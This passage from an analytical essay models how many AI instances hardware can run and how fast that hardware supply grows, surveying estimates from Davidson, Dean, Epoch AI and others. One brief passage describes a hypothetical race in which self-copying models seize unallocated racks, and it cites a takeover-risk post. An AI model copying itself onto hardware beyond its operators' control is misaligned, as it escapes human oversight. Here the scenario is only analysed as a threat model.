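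One argument for including hardware in the growth rate is that every new instance occupies some. On this view, copying a file to a disk is not a birth, so a birth rate that leaves out hardware counts copies that never run. Crawley and Tanaka similarly define their population so that copying weights adds to it only if the result is another active system that can help to add more. They would also represent scarcity through κ, the number of agents each success adds, and so include it in the growth rate rather than in a separate ceiling.

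Ecologists could answer that every birth in nature uses up resources too. A bacterium builds its offspring out of the broth, yet biologists measure its r when food is plentiful, to separate the organism's properties from those of its surroundings. Some ecology texts use r more loosely. *Population Growth and Regulation*, for example, treats r as varying with population density, which makes it a realised rate.

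There is a better argument for the reply in the work of Fronhofer and colleagues. Their simplest case has food flowing in at a concentration R₀, and consumers that find it at a rate a, turn it into offspring with an efficiency e, and die at a rate d. The intrinsic rate comes out as

r₀ = eaR₀ − d

Even with no crowding at all, the growth rate depends on how much food is supplied. The largest sustainable population depends on the same four quantities, so r and K are not independent. Mallet reaches a similar conclusion from several other models and argues that the letter K has misled ecologists into treating an outcome of births and deaths as a fixed property of the environment. Mallet prefers Verhulst's original form,

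(1/N) dN/dt = r − αN

where α measures how much each additional individual slows the growth of all. The population settles at r/α, so a higher r appears to raise the ceiling.

For AI instances this would be absurd, because faster copying does not create racks. In the nest box model, α equals b/T, so a tenfold increase in the birth rate multiplies α by nearly the same factor as r. The population settles at T(b − d)/b, which is always below T, the number of boxes. If every rack lost its copy of the model once a month, d would be 12 a year, and with b at 55,000 a year the population would settle 0.02 per cent below the number of racks. Mallet is right that the ceiling and the equilibrium differ, but they are nearly equal for a population that copies this fast.

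Instances also don't use up chips as organisms use up food. When a session ends, the server reuses its capacity for the next one. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, an operator could delete a digital mind and immediately run a newer one on the same hardware. A rack that runs 12,000 ten-minute sessions at a time starts 1.7 million sessions a day. The birth rate is about 53,000 a year per instance, but the death rate is just as high, so the population does not grow. Hardware is therefore more like a nesting site than a nutrient, which favours treating it as a ceiling on population size.

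Mallet's form is safer when r is negative and N is above K. In the usual r–K logistic equation, the two negative factors then multiply to a positive one, and the population rises to infinity in a finite time. The statistician Edwin Bidwell Wilson ridiculed the equation in 1925 because a fit to Canadian data gave Canada an infinite population by 2012. A company that retires a model while taking away its hardware has this combination of negative r and N above K, so the r–K form is unsuitable for predicting the decline.

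### Two rules from resource-limited growth

In the moving-ceiling model, the population's long-run growth rate is r or g, whichever is lower. This resembles Liebig's law of the minimum, which Carl Sprengel developed and Justus von Liebig popularised in the nineteenth century. The law holds that a crop's growth depends on whichever nutrient is scarcest relative to its needs, so adding potash to a field that lacks nitrogen does nothing. Similarly, a faster network does not help an AI population grow when the data centre is full.

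Jacques Monod's equation for microbes describes a gradual change from one limit to the other. If S is the concentration of the scarce nutrient, the growth rate is

μ = μ_max · S/(K_s + S)

where μ_max is the highest possible rate and K_s is the concentration at which growth reaches half of it. (This μ is a growth rate, unlike the μ for losses above.) With plenty of nutrient, growth is close to μ_max, and adding more hardly helps. When the nutrient is scarce, growth is roughly proportional to the amount available.

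For AI instances, S would be idle hardware and μ_max would be the copying rate r. A population that grows at g must then leave idle

S = K_s · g/(r − g)

If copying fell to half speed when only 480 racks were free, then with r = 55,000 and g = 1.5, about a hundredth of a rack would be idle on average. The logistic equation gave 1.3 racks. Both amounts are negligible, and the population grows at rate g in either case.

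Microbiologists use this effect in a device called a chemostat. A pump adds fresh broth to a vessel at a steady rate while an equal volume of liquid, microbes included, flows out. Once the population is steady, the microbes reproduce as fast as the outflow removes them. Bacteria that could divide every twenty minutes will divide once a day if the experimenter sets the pump that slowly. Their maximum division rate affects only how much food is left in the vessel. Chip production limits the growth of AI instances as the pump limits the growth of bacteria, and copying speed determines how much hardware stands idle.

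### Predictions that depend on the choice

Most predictions are the same under either definition. One person can put hardware in K and another can put it in the growth rate, and both can still write the same equation, draw the same curve for N, and agree on what would happen if chip production doubled or networks slowed down. Oikos' *Zombie ideas in ecology* warns that it is easy to mistake the symbols in a population model for real features of the world. An observer can count N, but the meaning of the parameters r and K depends on the equation.

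The definition of r matters when someone uses a value from one setting in another. In the replacement formula, a tiny AI population overtakes a human one within hours at the strict r, but takes years at a realised rate. The shorter time is correct only if enough idle hardware for the whole population already exists. Anyone who uses the strict r therefore has to state the hardware limit K as well. Using the realised rate instead requires checking that g will stay the same for all those years.

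The same confusion can make compatible forecasts look contradictory. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, report that self-replication could quickly lead to very large numbers of digital minds. They also list compute as a possible constraint, and capital as another once the numbers are large. The claim about self-replication concerns the intrinsic rate, while those about compute and capital concern the ceiling.

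Copying speed does matter in a race for idle hardware. Suppose two models each start with one copy and compete for 48,000 racks, each of which goes to whichever model arrives first. One model doubles every 400 seconds and the other every 800, so when the slower model has n copies, the faster one has n². When the racks are full, the slower model has about 219 and the faster one has the rest. The intrinsic rates almost entirely determine how the racks are divided, but once they are full, the total number of copies can grow no faster than the hardware. In an ordinary data centre, the owner decides which model runs on which rack, so a race like this would require hardware that nobody is allocating.

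## How many instances a training cluster or a stock of chips could run

When a training run ends, its cluster of chips is free to run the finished model, so it is an obvious place for the model's first large population. The number of training tokens and the length of the run give a rough estimate of how many instances would fit.

### From a training run to a number of instances

Training on a token starts with the same arithmetic as inference, which takes about 2 FLOP for each weight the model uses. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change. This takes about 4 FLOP per weight, because the software makes two calculations at each layer, one of how the error depends on the weights and one of how it depends on the layer's input. Training a model with P weights on D tokens therefore takes about 6PD FLOP. If the run lasts T seconds,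 the cluster performs about 6PD/T FLOP per second.

Generating a token afterwards takes about 2P FLOP, so the cluster can generate

(6PD/T) / 2P = 3D/T tokens per second.

The model's size, P, cancels out of the number of instances its training cluster could run. A model ten times larger needs ten times as much arithmetic for each token, but training it on the same data in the same time also takes a cluster ten times as fast. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, P counts only those weights and still cancels out.

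Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. The cluster can then generate about 5.8 million tokens a second, enough for 165,000 instances at 35 tokens a second each. A cluster that finished the same training in 45 days would be twice as fast and could run 330,000 instances.

### Where the rule goes wrong

The rule assumes that chips work as efficiently in inference as in training, which they usually don't. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a background paper for the AI 2027 scenario, assumes that training uses 40 per cent of the chips' peak arithmetic speed. Epoch AI puts the figure for inference at 5 to 30 per cent. At those rates, the cluster in the example could run between 21,000 and 124,000 instances. A developer who trained the model in a 16-bit number format could double both counts by running it in an 8-bit one, because an H100 performs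 twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

The rule also treats every token as output, although a model has to process its input too. If each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, only one token in nine is output. Of 5.8 million tokens a second, about 640,000 would then be output, enough for about 18,000 instances generating 35 tokens a second each. This correction overlaps with the one for efficiency, because processing input keeps the arithmetic units busier than generating output does. Applying both in full would make the estimate too low.

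For long contexts, memory can be a tighter limit than arithmetic. About 930 H100s, running at 40 per cent of their 16-bit speed, could train a model like Kimi K2.6 on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days. Together they would have about 74 TB of high-bandwidth memory. The KV caches of 165,000 instances with 8,000 tokens of context each would take up 46 TB, which leaves some room for the weights. With 128,000 tokens each, the caches would need 740 TB, ten times the cluster's memory, so the cluster could hold fewer than 17,000 of these instances.

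Coding agents and similar programs often have long contexts, most of which the server has already processed. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85 per cent of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, came from cached prompts. For such agents, 3D/T is the wrong calculation because it ignores the memory that the contexts occupy and measures arithmetic that the server mostly skips.

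Newer chips have improved more in memory and in the links between chips than in arithmetic, so the error also depends on the hardware. Epoch AI's inference index assumes 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens per request. By that measure, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, a much bigger advantage than in peak 8-bit speed, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The index is also a calculation, and a GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput when Epoch AI checked it on Kimi K3.

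Reinforcement learning breaks the rule in a different way. The model generates many attempts, and the developer trains it on only some of them, so much of the cluster's work is already inference. If the cluster generates k tokens for every token it trains on, it does (6 + 2k)P FLOP per training token, and its capacity is

(3 + k)D/T tokens per second.

Dean guesses that one method of producing training data, in which software searches through a model's answers and grades them, generated about 16 tokens for each one worth keeping. With k = 16, the capacity is 19D/T, more than six times what the simple rule gives. The error can be even larger for someone who knows only the number of tokens in pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns from a huge collection of text. Dean expects pre-training to fall from 60 per cent of the computation in training runs in 2024 to 5 per cent in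 late 2027. At 5 per cent, applying the rule to the pre-training tokens and the length of the whole run would give a result twenty times too low. A developer in this position can get a better figure from the cluster's logs, which show how many tokens it generated per second.

A company also has more hardware than its training cluster. Dean estimates that training runs took 40 per cent of OpenAI's computing in 2024, so using all of it to run a new model would have allowed about two and a half times as many instances as using the training share alone. Renting or taking other chips could raise the number further, up to most of the world's supply.

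### Estimates from 2022 to 2024

In one of the early estimates, the 2022 blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that whoever built the first human-level AI could use as much computation as it took to train it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. For example, if training took 10^30 FLOP and each copy needed 10^14 FLOP per second, the same computation would provide 10^16 seconds of running time, enough to run about 320 million copies for a year each.

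That figure counts years of work rather than instances running at the same time. The two are equal only if training takes a year. If training took three months, the cluster could run four times that number of copies at once.

In 2023, Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of GPT-4 OpenAI could run on the cluster that trained it. OpenAI hadn't published the model's size or training data, so he started from an estimate of 3×10^25 FLOP for a training run of 115 days, which implies that the cluster delivered 3×10^18 FLOP per second. He inferred that the model had about 500 billion parameters from Chinchilla scaling, a rule of thumb that developers get the most from their training compute by using about 20 tokens of training data per parameter. Each token would then take 10^12 FLOP to generate, and the cluster could generate 3 million tokens a second. At 10 tokens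 a second per copy, that would be enough for 300,000 copies.

The 3D/T rule gives the same answer. With 20 tokens for each of 500 billion parameters, D is 10 trillion, and 3D/T is 3 million tokens a second. Davidson then assumed that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would each have ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training data as the model before. The number of copies rose to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6, because D grows tenfold each time and the number of parameters cancels out.

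Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, based on the clusters he expected by about 2027. He also expected each instance to work at 10 to 100 times human speed, since models could already read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. At those speeds, a million instances would be equivalent to 10 million to 100 million people. He gave no calculation for the number of instances.

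Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the inference chips available once AI could do human researchers' work would run perhaps 100 million "human-equivalents". He took a person's inner monologue to be 100 tokens a minute, about a sixth of Davidson's rate. He also assumed that the cost of a token would stay roughly constant as models improved, pointing out that GPT-4 cost less to use in 2024 than GPT-3 had at its release.

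Over several generations of models, the estimate depends more on the assumed growth in computation per token than on the starting number. Suppose that training computation grows ten-thousandfold after GPT-4 and training still takes the same time, so the cluster must be ten thousand times as fast. Under Chinchilla scaling, parameters and data each grow a hundredfold, so each token takes a hundred times as much computation, and Davidson's 300,000 copies become 30 million. If computation per token stays flat, they become 3 billion. If it rises as fast as training computation, the number stays at 300,000.

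Real models have not followed the Chinchilla rule closely. Davidson's assumption implied that GPT-5 would have 5 trillion parameters, 17 to 100 times Epoch AI's guess for the number it uses per token. Developers who expect to serve a model to hundreds of millions of people have good reason to train a smaller one for longer, because the extra training is a one-time cost and the smaller size saves money on every token. This makes D larger, so the cluster can run more instances than Chinchilla scaling predicts.

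### Copies against speed in the AI 2027 forecast

Dean's forecast starts from memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic. Dean considers a chip that a leading AI company might design for its own use in 2027, with 17.8 TB of high-bandwidth memory and a bandwidth of 720 TB per second. The chip would equal 100 H100s in arithmetic and 200 in bandwidth. It would run a model with 10 trillion parameters at 4 bits each, which takes up 5 TB.

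To run as many copies as possible, Dean fills most of the remaining memory with contexts. A chip has room for about 440 contexts averaging 20,000 tokens. For each new token, the chip has to read the weights and all the contexts, a total of 16 TB, which it can do 45 times a second. A thousand chips would run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each.

To make each copy as fast as possible, Dean spreads the weights over ten chips and runs only ten copies on them. The ten chips have a combined bandwidth of 7,200 TB per second and need to read only 5.3 TB per step, so each copy produces 1,350 tokens a second. A thousand chips would run 1,000 copies this way. Each copy would be 30 times faster, but total output would fall from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million, because each read of the weights serves only ten copies.

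Dean expects the company to choose something in between, and to have 10,000 of these chips, about 6 per cent of its computing capacity, for automated research by the end of 2027. The forecast's summary gives about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words a second. Its more detailed table gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, which is less than half as much output.

Both versions depend on events in the scenario. The chip did not exist when Dean wrote, and the model shrinks from 10 trillion to 2 trillion parameters during 2027 because AI systems have become very good at improving AI. However, Dean's assumption about context is pessimistic by 2026 standards, since it implies about 1.25 megabytes of cache per token, roughly 36 times as much as Kimi K2.6 needs. With caches as small as Kimi's, the chips could hold far more copies, or the same number with much longer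 contexts.

### OpenAI's hardware in 2025

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "human-equivalent digital workers" OpenAI could deploy. This required knowing how many tokens the company's models could generate in a day, which Epoch AI estimated in two ways.

Epoch AI used press reports suggesting that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. It estimated that 44 per cent of these, or about 480,000, were used for running models, and calculated that they could deliver around 10^25 FLOP a day. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per GPT-5 token, that is enough for between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

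On the usage side, Epoch AI estimated that ChatGPT sent 4 billion messages a day with an average length of 4,000 tokens. Adding a quarter for programs that use OpenAI's models directly gave 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined this with its hardware-based estimate to get a median of 19 trillion a day, or 220 million a second. The agreement between the two estimates is reassuring, although the usage estimate measures what customers asked for and would underestimate capacity if OpenAI had a lot of idle hardware.

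At 240,000 tokens for a day of human thought, 19 trillion tokens equal 80 million workers. But a model may need more tokens than a person to get the same thing done, so Epoch AI also looked at software tasks that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had timed with human programmers. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on a task that took a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. By that measure, OpenAI had 2.4 million to 24 million digital workers.

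Combining the two conversions gave a median of 7 million AI workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Epoch AI called the calculation speculative and noted that AI could not yet do everything their human counterparts do. It didn't rely on the software tasks alone because GPT-5 can do other work, such as translating a text, with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest.

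At 35 tokens a second each, 220 million tokens a second would be enough for 6.3 million instances running at once. None of the earlier figures measures this, and its closeness to 7 million is a coincidence. An instance that runs all day at that speed generates 3 million tokens, which is the work of more than twelve people based on the thinking-speed conversion, or between 0.4 and 4 people based on the software tasks.

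A much older approach divides the available computation by that of a human brain. A common estimate for the brain is 10^15 FLOP per second, or nearly 10^20 a day, so OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day would be enough for only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but the difference is only a factor of 70.

The gap comes from assuming, in the brain calculation, that a digital worker needs as much arithmetic as a brain. At the speed of human thought, about 8.3 tokens a second, GPT-5 would use between 0.8 and 5 trillion FLOP per second, a few hundred to a thousand times less than the brain figure. Brain-scale computation could be a sensible guess for a future system that did everything a person can, but it is a poor guide to how many instances of an existing language model a given set of chips can run.

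### Chips shipped through 2027

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarises a larger estimate that Epoch AI published in October 2026, covering the world's supply of new hardware instead of one company's. Its unit is the agent, meaning an instance that runs continuously, using a model like those behind Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

Epoch AI first calculates how many GB300 chips could be made with the high-bandwidth memory projected to ship from 2025 through 2027. It starts from memory because a memory shortage limits chip production. Each GB300 has 288 GB, so a million terabytes would be enough for about 3.5 million chips. Epoch AI then multiplies the number of chips by the number of agents each could run.

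The estimate is 33 to 171 million agents running at once for today's most capable models, according to the full study's listing in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. It is about 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model whose weights anyone can download. By this estimate, an agent running on one of the most capable models needs 11 to 58 times as much hardware as a DeepSeek agent.

DeepSeek's weights are public, so anyone with the chips can measure how many sessions a server handles. Frontier model developers don't publish comparable measurements. Epoch AI also used the cost of an agent-hour in its estimates, but a price can include profit, unused capacity and other expenses, so it is a less direct measure of hardware use than a benchmark.

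NVIDIA published an AgentPerf result of 57.5 agents per GB300. At that rate, the DeepSeek figure of 1.9 billion agents would require 33 million chips. With that many chips, the frontier estimate would mean between one and five agents per chip. Epoch AI may have used a different benchmark result, so these numbers are only a rough guide to scale. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* also gives NVIDIA's figure of 61,400 agents per megawatt. At that rate, 1.9 billion agents would need about 31 gigawatts of electricity.

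Li and Bye convert agents into full-time workers by comparing hours. A week has 168 hours and an employee works about 40 of them, so an agent that never stops works as many hours as 4.2 employees. At that rate, 33 to 171 million agents are equivalent to about 140 to 700 million full-time workers, and 1.9 billion agents to about 8 billion. The United States, by comparison, has about 100 million knowledge workers.

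The conversion does not adjust for speed or quality. An agent may produce in an hour what takes a person a day, or spend the hour on something that a person then has to redo. Epoch AI tried to correct for this in its October 2025 estimate by using the software tasks, so its 7 million "workers" and the 140 to 700 million here are in different units. Comparing the two figures therefore does not show that the workforce will grow at least twentyfold.

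Li and Bye warn that data-centre construction could delay the use of the hardware. Developers will also need some of the chips for training and experiments. If only 20 per cent of the hardware ran frontier agents, there would be between 7 million and 34 million of them.

Li and Bye use the same 20 per cent to work out what the AI companies would have to earn. At current prices, selling that much inference would bring in between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. If revenues keep growing fivefold a year, as they have recently, they will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. For customers to use all that capacity, prices would have to fall or revenues would have to grow faster. Otherwise some of it would stand idle and demand would limit the number of agents, so the estimate is best read as a ceiling.

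### Why the estimates differ

The table below includes one more estimate, for the GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025. It is the total output that Epoch AI calculated in May 2026, divided by 35 tokens a second.

| Estimate | Hardware | Speed | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D/T example | Cluster that trains on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days | 35 tokens/s | Instances | 165,000 |
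| Karnofsky, 2022 | Computation of one training run | Human level | Copies that run for a year | Several hundred million |
| Davidson, 2023 | GPT-4's training cluster | 10 tokens/s | Copies | 300,000 |
| Amodei, 2024 | Training cluster of about 2027 | 10–100 times human | Instances | Millions |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Inference chips available when AI matches researchers | 100 tokens/min | Human-equivalents | Perhaps 100 million |
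| Dean, 2025 | 6% of one company's hardware in late 2027 | 50 times human | Copies | About 1 million |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | OpenAI's inference hardware | 240,000 to 8 million tokens/day | Digital workers | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |
| Brain comparison | The same | 10^15 FLOP/s | Brain-equivalents | About 100,000 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | GB200 and GB300 racks sold by end of 2025, running Kimi K2.6 | 35 tokens/s | Sessions | 14 million (128,000-token inputs) to 570 million (8,000-token inputs) |
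| Li and Bye, 2026, frontier models | Chips shipped 2025–2027 | Runs continuously | Agents | 33–171 million |
| Li and Bye, 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro | The same | Runs continuously | Agents | About 1.9 billion |

The estimates range from 600,000 to 100 million individuals, but they differ much less in tokens generated per second. Aschenbrenner's 100 million human-equivalents, at 100 tokens a minute each, would generate about 170 million tokens a second. Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI in 2025 is 220 million, and the 600,000 copies in Dean's table would generate about 260 million, a little over 50% more than Aschenbrenner's.

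The number of instances a single cluster can run also depends on the speed chosen. The 5.8 million tokens a second in the 3D/T example are enough for 165,000 instances at 35 tokens a second, about 700,000 at the speed of human thought as Epoch AI measures it, or 3.5 million at Aschenbrenner's 100 tokens a minute. At Dean's 430 tokens a second, they would be enough for only 13,000, and the actual number would be lower because running sessions faster reduces the cluster's total output.

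Other differences come from what the hardware can do. The same racks run forty times as many short requests as long ones, and the same chips run at least eleven times as many DeepSeek agents as frontier agents. More hardware also raises the result, and the estimates range from one company's training cluster to three years of the world's chip production. The estimates by Li and Bye are the most useful for forecasting how many instances will run at once, because they use measured performance and a clearly defined unit, though their frontier range still covers a factor of five.

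### A large first population is a jump

An AI model can go from one running instance to a million within hours of the end of its training, if a large enough cluster is available. This is another burst of copying onto idle hardware, and it ends when the cluster is full, so it isn't a sustained growth rate.

A larger initial population raises N₀ in the equation for exponential growth but does not change the growth rate, r. On a graph with a logarithmic scale, it moves the line up but keeps the slope the same. A developer that starts with a million instances will always have ten times as many as one that starts with 100,000, if both grow at the same rate.

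A jump that multiplies the population by J brings later population sizes forward by ln J / r years, where r is the continuous annual growth rate. Dean expected the leading company's computing capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, which is an r of 1.22. At that rate, going from one instance to a million would take about 11 years. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it would take about three months longer.

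The same formula can convert the uncertainty in the published estimates into years of growth. The top of Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI is 750 times the bottom, a difference equal to a little over five years of growth at 3.4-fold a year. The difference between 33 and 171 million frontier agents equals about 16 months of growth at the same rate. An uncertainty of five years is large when predicting when AI instances will reach a certain number, but it doesn't affect how fast they will multiply after that.

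Confusing the initial filling of a cluster with the growth that follows produces absurd forecasts. Suppose a model starts with one instance, fills a cluster with a million on the first day, and then grows 3.4-fold a year with the hardware. After a year there are 3.4 million instances. Someone who compared only the start and end of that year would calculate an r of 15 and predict 11.6 trillion instances a year later, when the actual number would be 11.6 million.

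The total AI population can also jump by less than the new model's population. If the developer immediately starts another training run on the cluster, the new model has to run elsewhere. If the new model takes over chips that ran an older model, its population rises by a million while the older model's falls, perhaps by about as much. The total rises only to the extent that chips that were idle or used for training switch to inference, or that the new model needs less hardware per instance.

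In Davidson's projection, each new generation of GPT starts with ten times as many copies as the last, because the training cluster is a hundred times faster and the model takes ten times as much computing power to run. If the generations came two years apart, the starting populations would grow about 3.2-fold a year. That pace can continue only if developers can keep making each generation's training cluster a hundred times faster than the last.

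## How fast the supply of inference hardware grows

If the hardware per instance and the population's share of total inference capacity, C, stay fixed, a population that fills its hardware grows at the same rate as C. Published estimates of global growth range from 2.5-fold to 4.6-fold a year, equivalent to doubling times of nine months and five and a half months. Much of that spread comes from differences in what is measured. Some estimates are based on the chips sold in a quarter and others on all the chips sold so far, and some use arithmetic speed while others use the ability to serve agents.

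### Sales and stock

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is a growth rate r of 0.92 a year and a doubling time of nine months. In its earlier series, capacity grew 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90 per cent interval 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold), an r of 1.19 and a doubling time of seven months.

The estimates differ mainly in the years they cover. The earlier one described the growth of total capacity, but Epoch AI fitted its trend line to quarterly sales. That line starts in 2022, so it includes the 2023 rush for H100s, when sales grew roughly sixfold, while a line that starts in 2024 excludes it.

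Growth may have slowed further since 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that this slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips. Nvidia had not yet booked sales of its next chip, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026, according to Epoch AI. Meanwhile, Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, twice as much as in its second.

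Instances run on every chip in service, not just on this quarter's deliveries, so the ceiling K depends on the accumulated stock. Let S be the stock and s the sales per year. If nobody scraps any chips, the stock grows at the proportional rate y = s/S. When sales grow at a rate g,

(1/y) dy/dt = g − y

y falls when the stock is growing faster than sales and rises when it is growing more slowly, so the stock ends up growing at the same rate as sales. This is the logistic equation again, with a growth rate in place of a population. With g around 0.9, most of the adjustment takes a year or two.

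Epoch AI's quarterly sales figures add up to a stock of 1.0 million H100-equivalents by September 2023, 5.0 million a year later and 16.5 million by September 2025. The last row below uses Epoch AI's published rates.

| Year to | Growth of quarterly sales | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 3.5-fold | 4.8-fold |
| September 2025 | 2.9-fold | 3.3-fold |
| June 2026 | about 2.5-fold (trend since 2024) | 2.6-fold |

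Until recently the stock was still catching up with the 2023 boom, but its growth rate has now fallen almost to that of sales. The 4.8 is a little too high, because before 2024 the table covers only Nvidia and Google, which made over 90 per cent of the total. The table also starts from zero in 2022, and multiples measured from the first few quarters of such a count are a poor guide to current growth. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) may have used a similar starting point to arrive at a thousandfold increase in AI computing capacity since the beginning of 2022, which would be about fivefold a year.

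Epoch AI does not account for scrapped chips, but this makes almost no difference while growth is 2.5-fold a year, because chips more than five years old then make up about 1 per cent of the stock. If sales stopped growing, scrapping would eventually offset a large part of each year's deliveries.

### Capacity for agents

The arithmetic speed of the stock of AI chips, counted in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Its capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. This is a growth rate r of 1.53 per year, or a doubling time of five and a half months. The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* gives a 90 per cent interval of 4.2-fold to 5.1-fold for the growth in capacity, which covers uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies shipped.

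The larger number comes from Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which Li (2026) introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The index estimates how many agent requests a chip could serve at the same time. Besides arithmetic speed, the estimate depends on memory size and bandwidth, how fast chips exchange data, and whether they can calculate in compact number formats.

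A rough calculation with Kimi K2.6 shows why memory and links between chips matter so much for this workload. At 35 kilobytes per token, the 262,000-token context that the index assumes takes about 9.2 GB. An H200 has 141 GB of HBM and shares a server with seven others, so a 500 GB set of weights takes 62.5 GB of each chip and leaves room for about eight contexts. A GB300 has 288 GB, and fast links join 72 of them in a rack. If the whole rack shares one set of weights, the weights take only 7 GB of each chip and leave room for about thirty contexts. The GB300 therefore has about twice the memory of the H200 but holds more than three and a half times as many contexts. It also has higher bandwidth and faster arithmetic, and Epoch AI's model puts it eight times ahead of the H200.

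By mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up half of the stock's arithmetic speed and 73 per cent of its capacity for agents, so they had about 2.7 times as much agent capacity per unit of arithmetic speed as the other chips. Companies were changing the mix of chips as well as enlarging the stock, and the change in mix accounts for the difference between 2.6 and 4.6. This source of growth is limited, because a stock made up entirely of Blackwell chips would have only 46 per cent more agent capacity per unit of arithmetic speed than the mid-2026 stock.

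Epoch AI expects slower growth for two reasons. First, the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. Because growth in the stock follows growth in sales, it should fall gradually from 4.6-fold towards 3.3-fold. Second, the next generation of chips is a smaller improvement. In the model, the gain from a GB300 to a VR200, the first Rubin chip, is 2.2-fold, compared with eightfold from an H200 to a GB300.

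These estimates use calculated performance, and the GB300 reached only about half of its calculated throughput on Kimi K3. An error that affected every chip by the same proportion would not change the growth rate. If only Blackwell chips fell short, growth would be lower, though probably not by much. Blackwell chips supplied 73 per cent of the calculated capacity in mid-2026 and perhaps half of it a year earlier. Halving their contribution in both years would reduce growth from 4.6-fold to about 3.9-fold.

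The index also covers only one kind of work. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that agents doing different jobs on differently designed models can need very different amounts of arithmetic per unit of memory or bandwidth. A population of agents with short contexts would have gained less from the same new chips, so the 4.6-fold figure does not apply to instances in general.

| What is growing | Period | Multiple per year | r (per year) | Doubling time |
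|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power sold | Since 2022, earlier series | 3.3 | 1.19 | 7.0 months |
| Computing power sold | Since 2024 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 9.1 months |
| Stock of computing power | 2025 | 3 | 1.10 | 7.6 months |
| Stock of computing power | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 2.6 | 0.96 | 8.7 months |
| Memory bandwidth shipped | Long-run trend | 4.0–4.5 | 1.39–1.50 | 5.5–6.0 months |
| Agent capacity sold | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 3.3 | 1.19 | 7.0 months |
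| Stock of agent capacity | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 4.6 | 1.53 | 5.5 months |

The row for memory bandwidth comes from Epoch AI, which multiplied the number of each chip shipped by its bandwidth to get a total of 68 to 75 million TB per second. Bandwidth has grown faster than arithmetic capacity, which favours decoding and long contexts. Like the other rows, this one is based on chips shipped, some of which do not yet have a data centre to house them.

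### Logic dies, memory and packaging

Making an AI chip requires one or more logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic), several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a packaging process that joins them. The usual process is TSMC's CoWoS, which mounts the dies and memory close together on a shared base. The scarcest of the three limits how many chips can be made.

Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the four largest chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic dies. It concluded that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks that year.

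AI chip designers already buy nearly all HBM and CoWoS packaging, so producing more for them requires more equipment. When they need more logic dies, they can outbid the makers of phones and laptops for space in existing factories. A share of 90 per cent does not by itself prove a shortage, because hardly anyone else buys HBM or CoWoS packaging and the share would be high even in a glut.

**Logic dies.** TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's advanced logic dies. Dies are fabricated about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. If the AI industry's demand for dies grew 2.5-fold a year, as fast as its sales of computing power, it would rise from 12 per cent of 2025 production to all of it in about two years and four months. It should take longer than that, because newer chips get more computing power out of each die and TSMC is expanding. After that, growth would depend on new factories,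 which usually take two years or more to build and equip.

Second Thoughts points out that before ChatGPT, factories were already producing close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to AI designs. AI hardware grew as fast as it did partly because chipmakers could convert capacity already built for other products. They can convert that capacity only once, and for logic dies the conversion is still under way.

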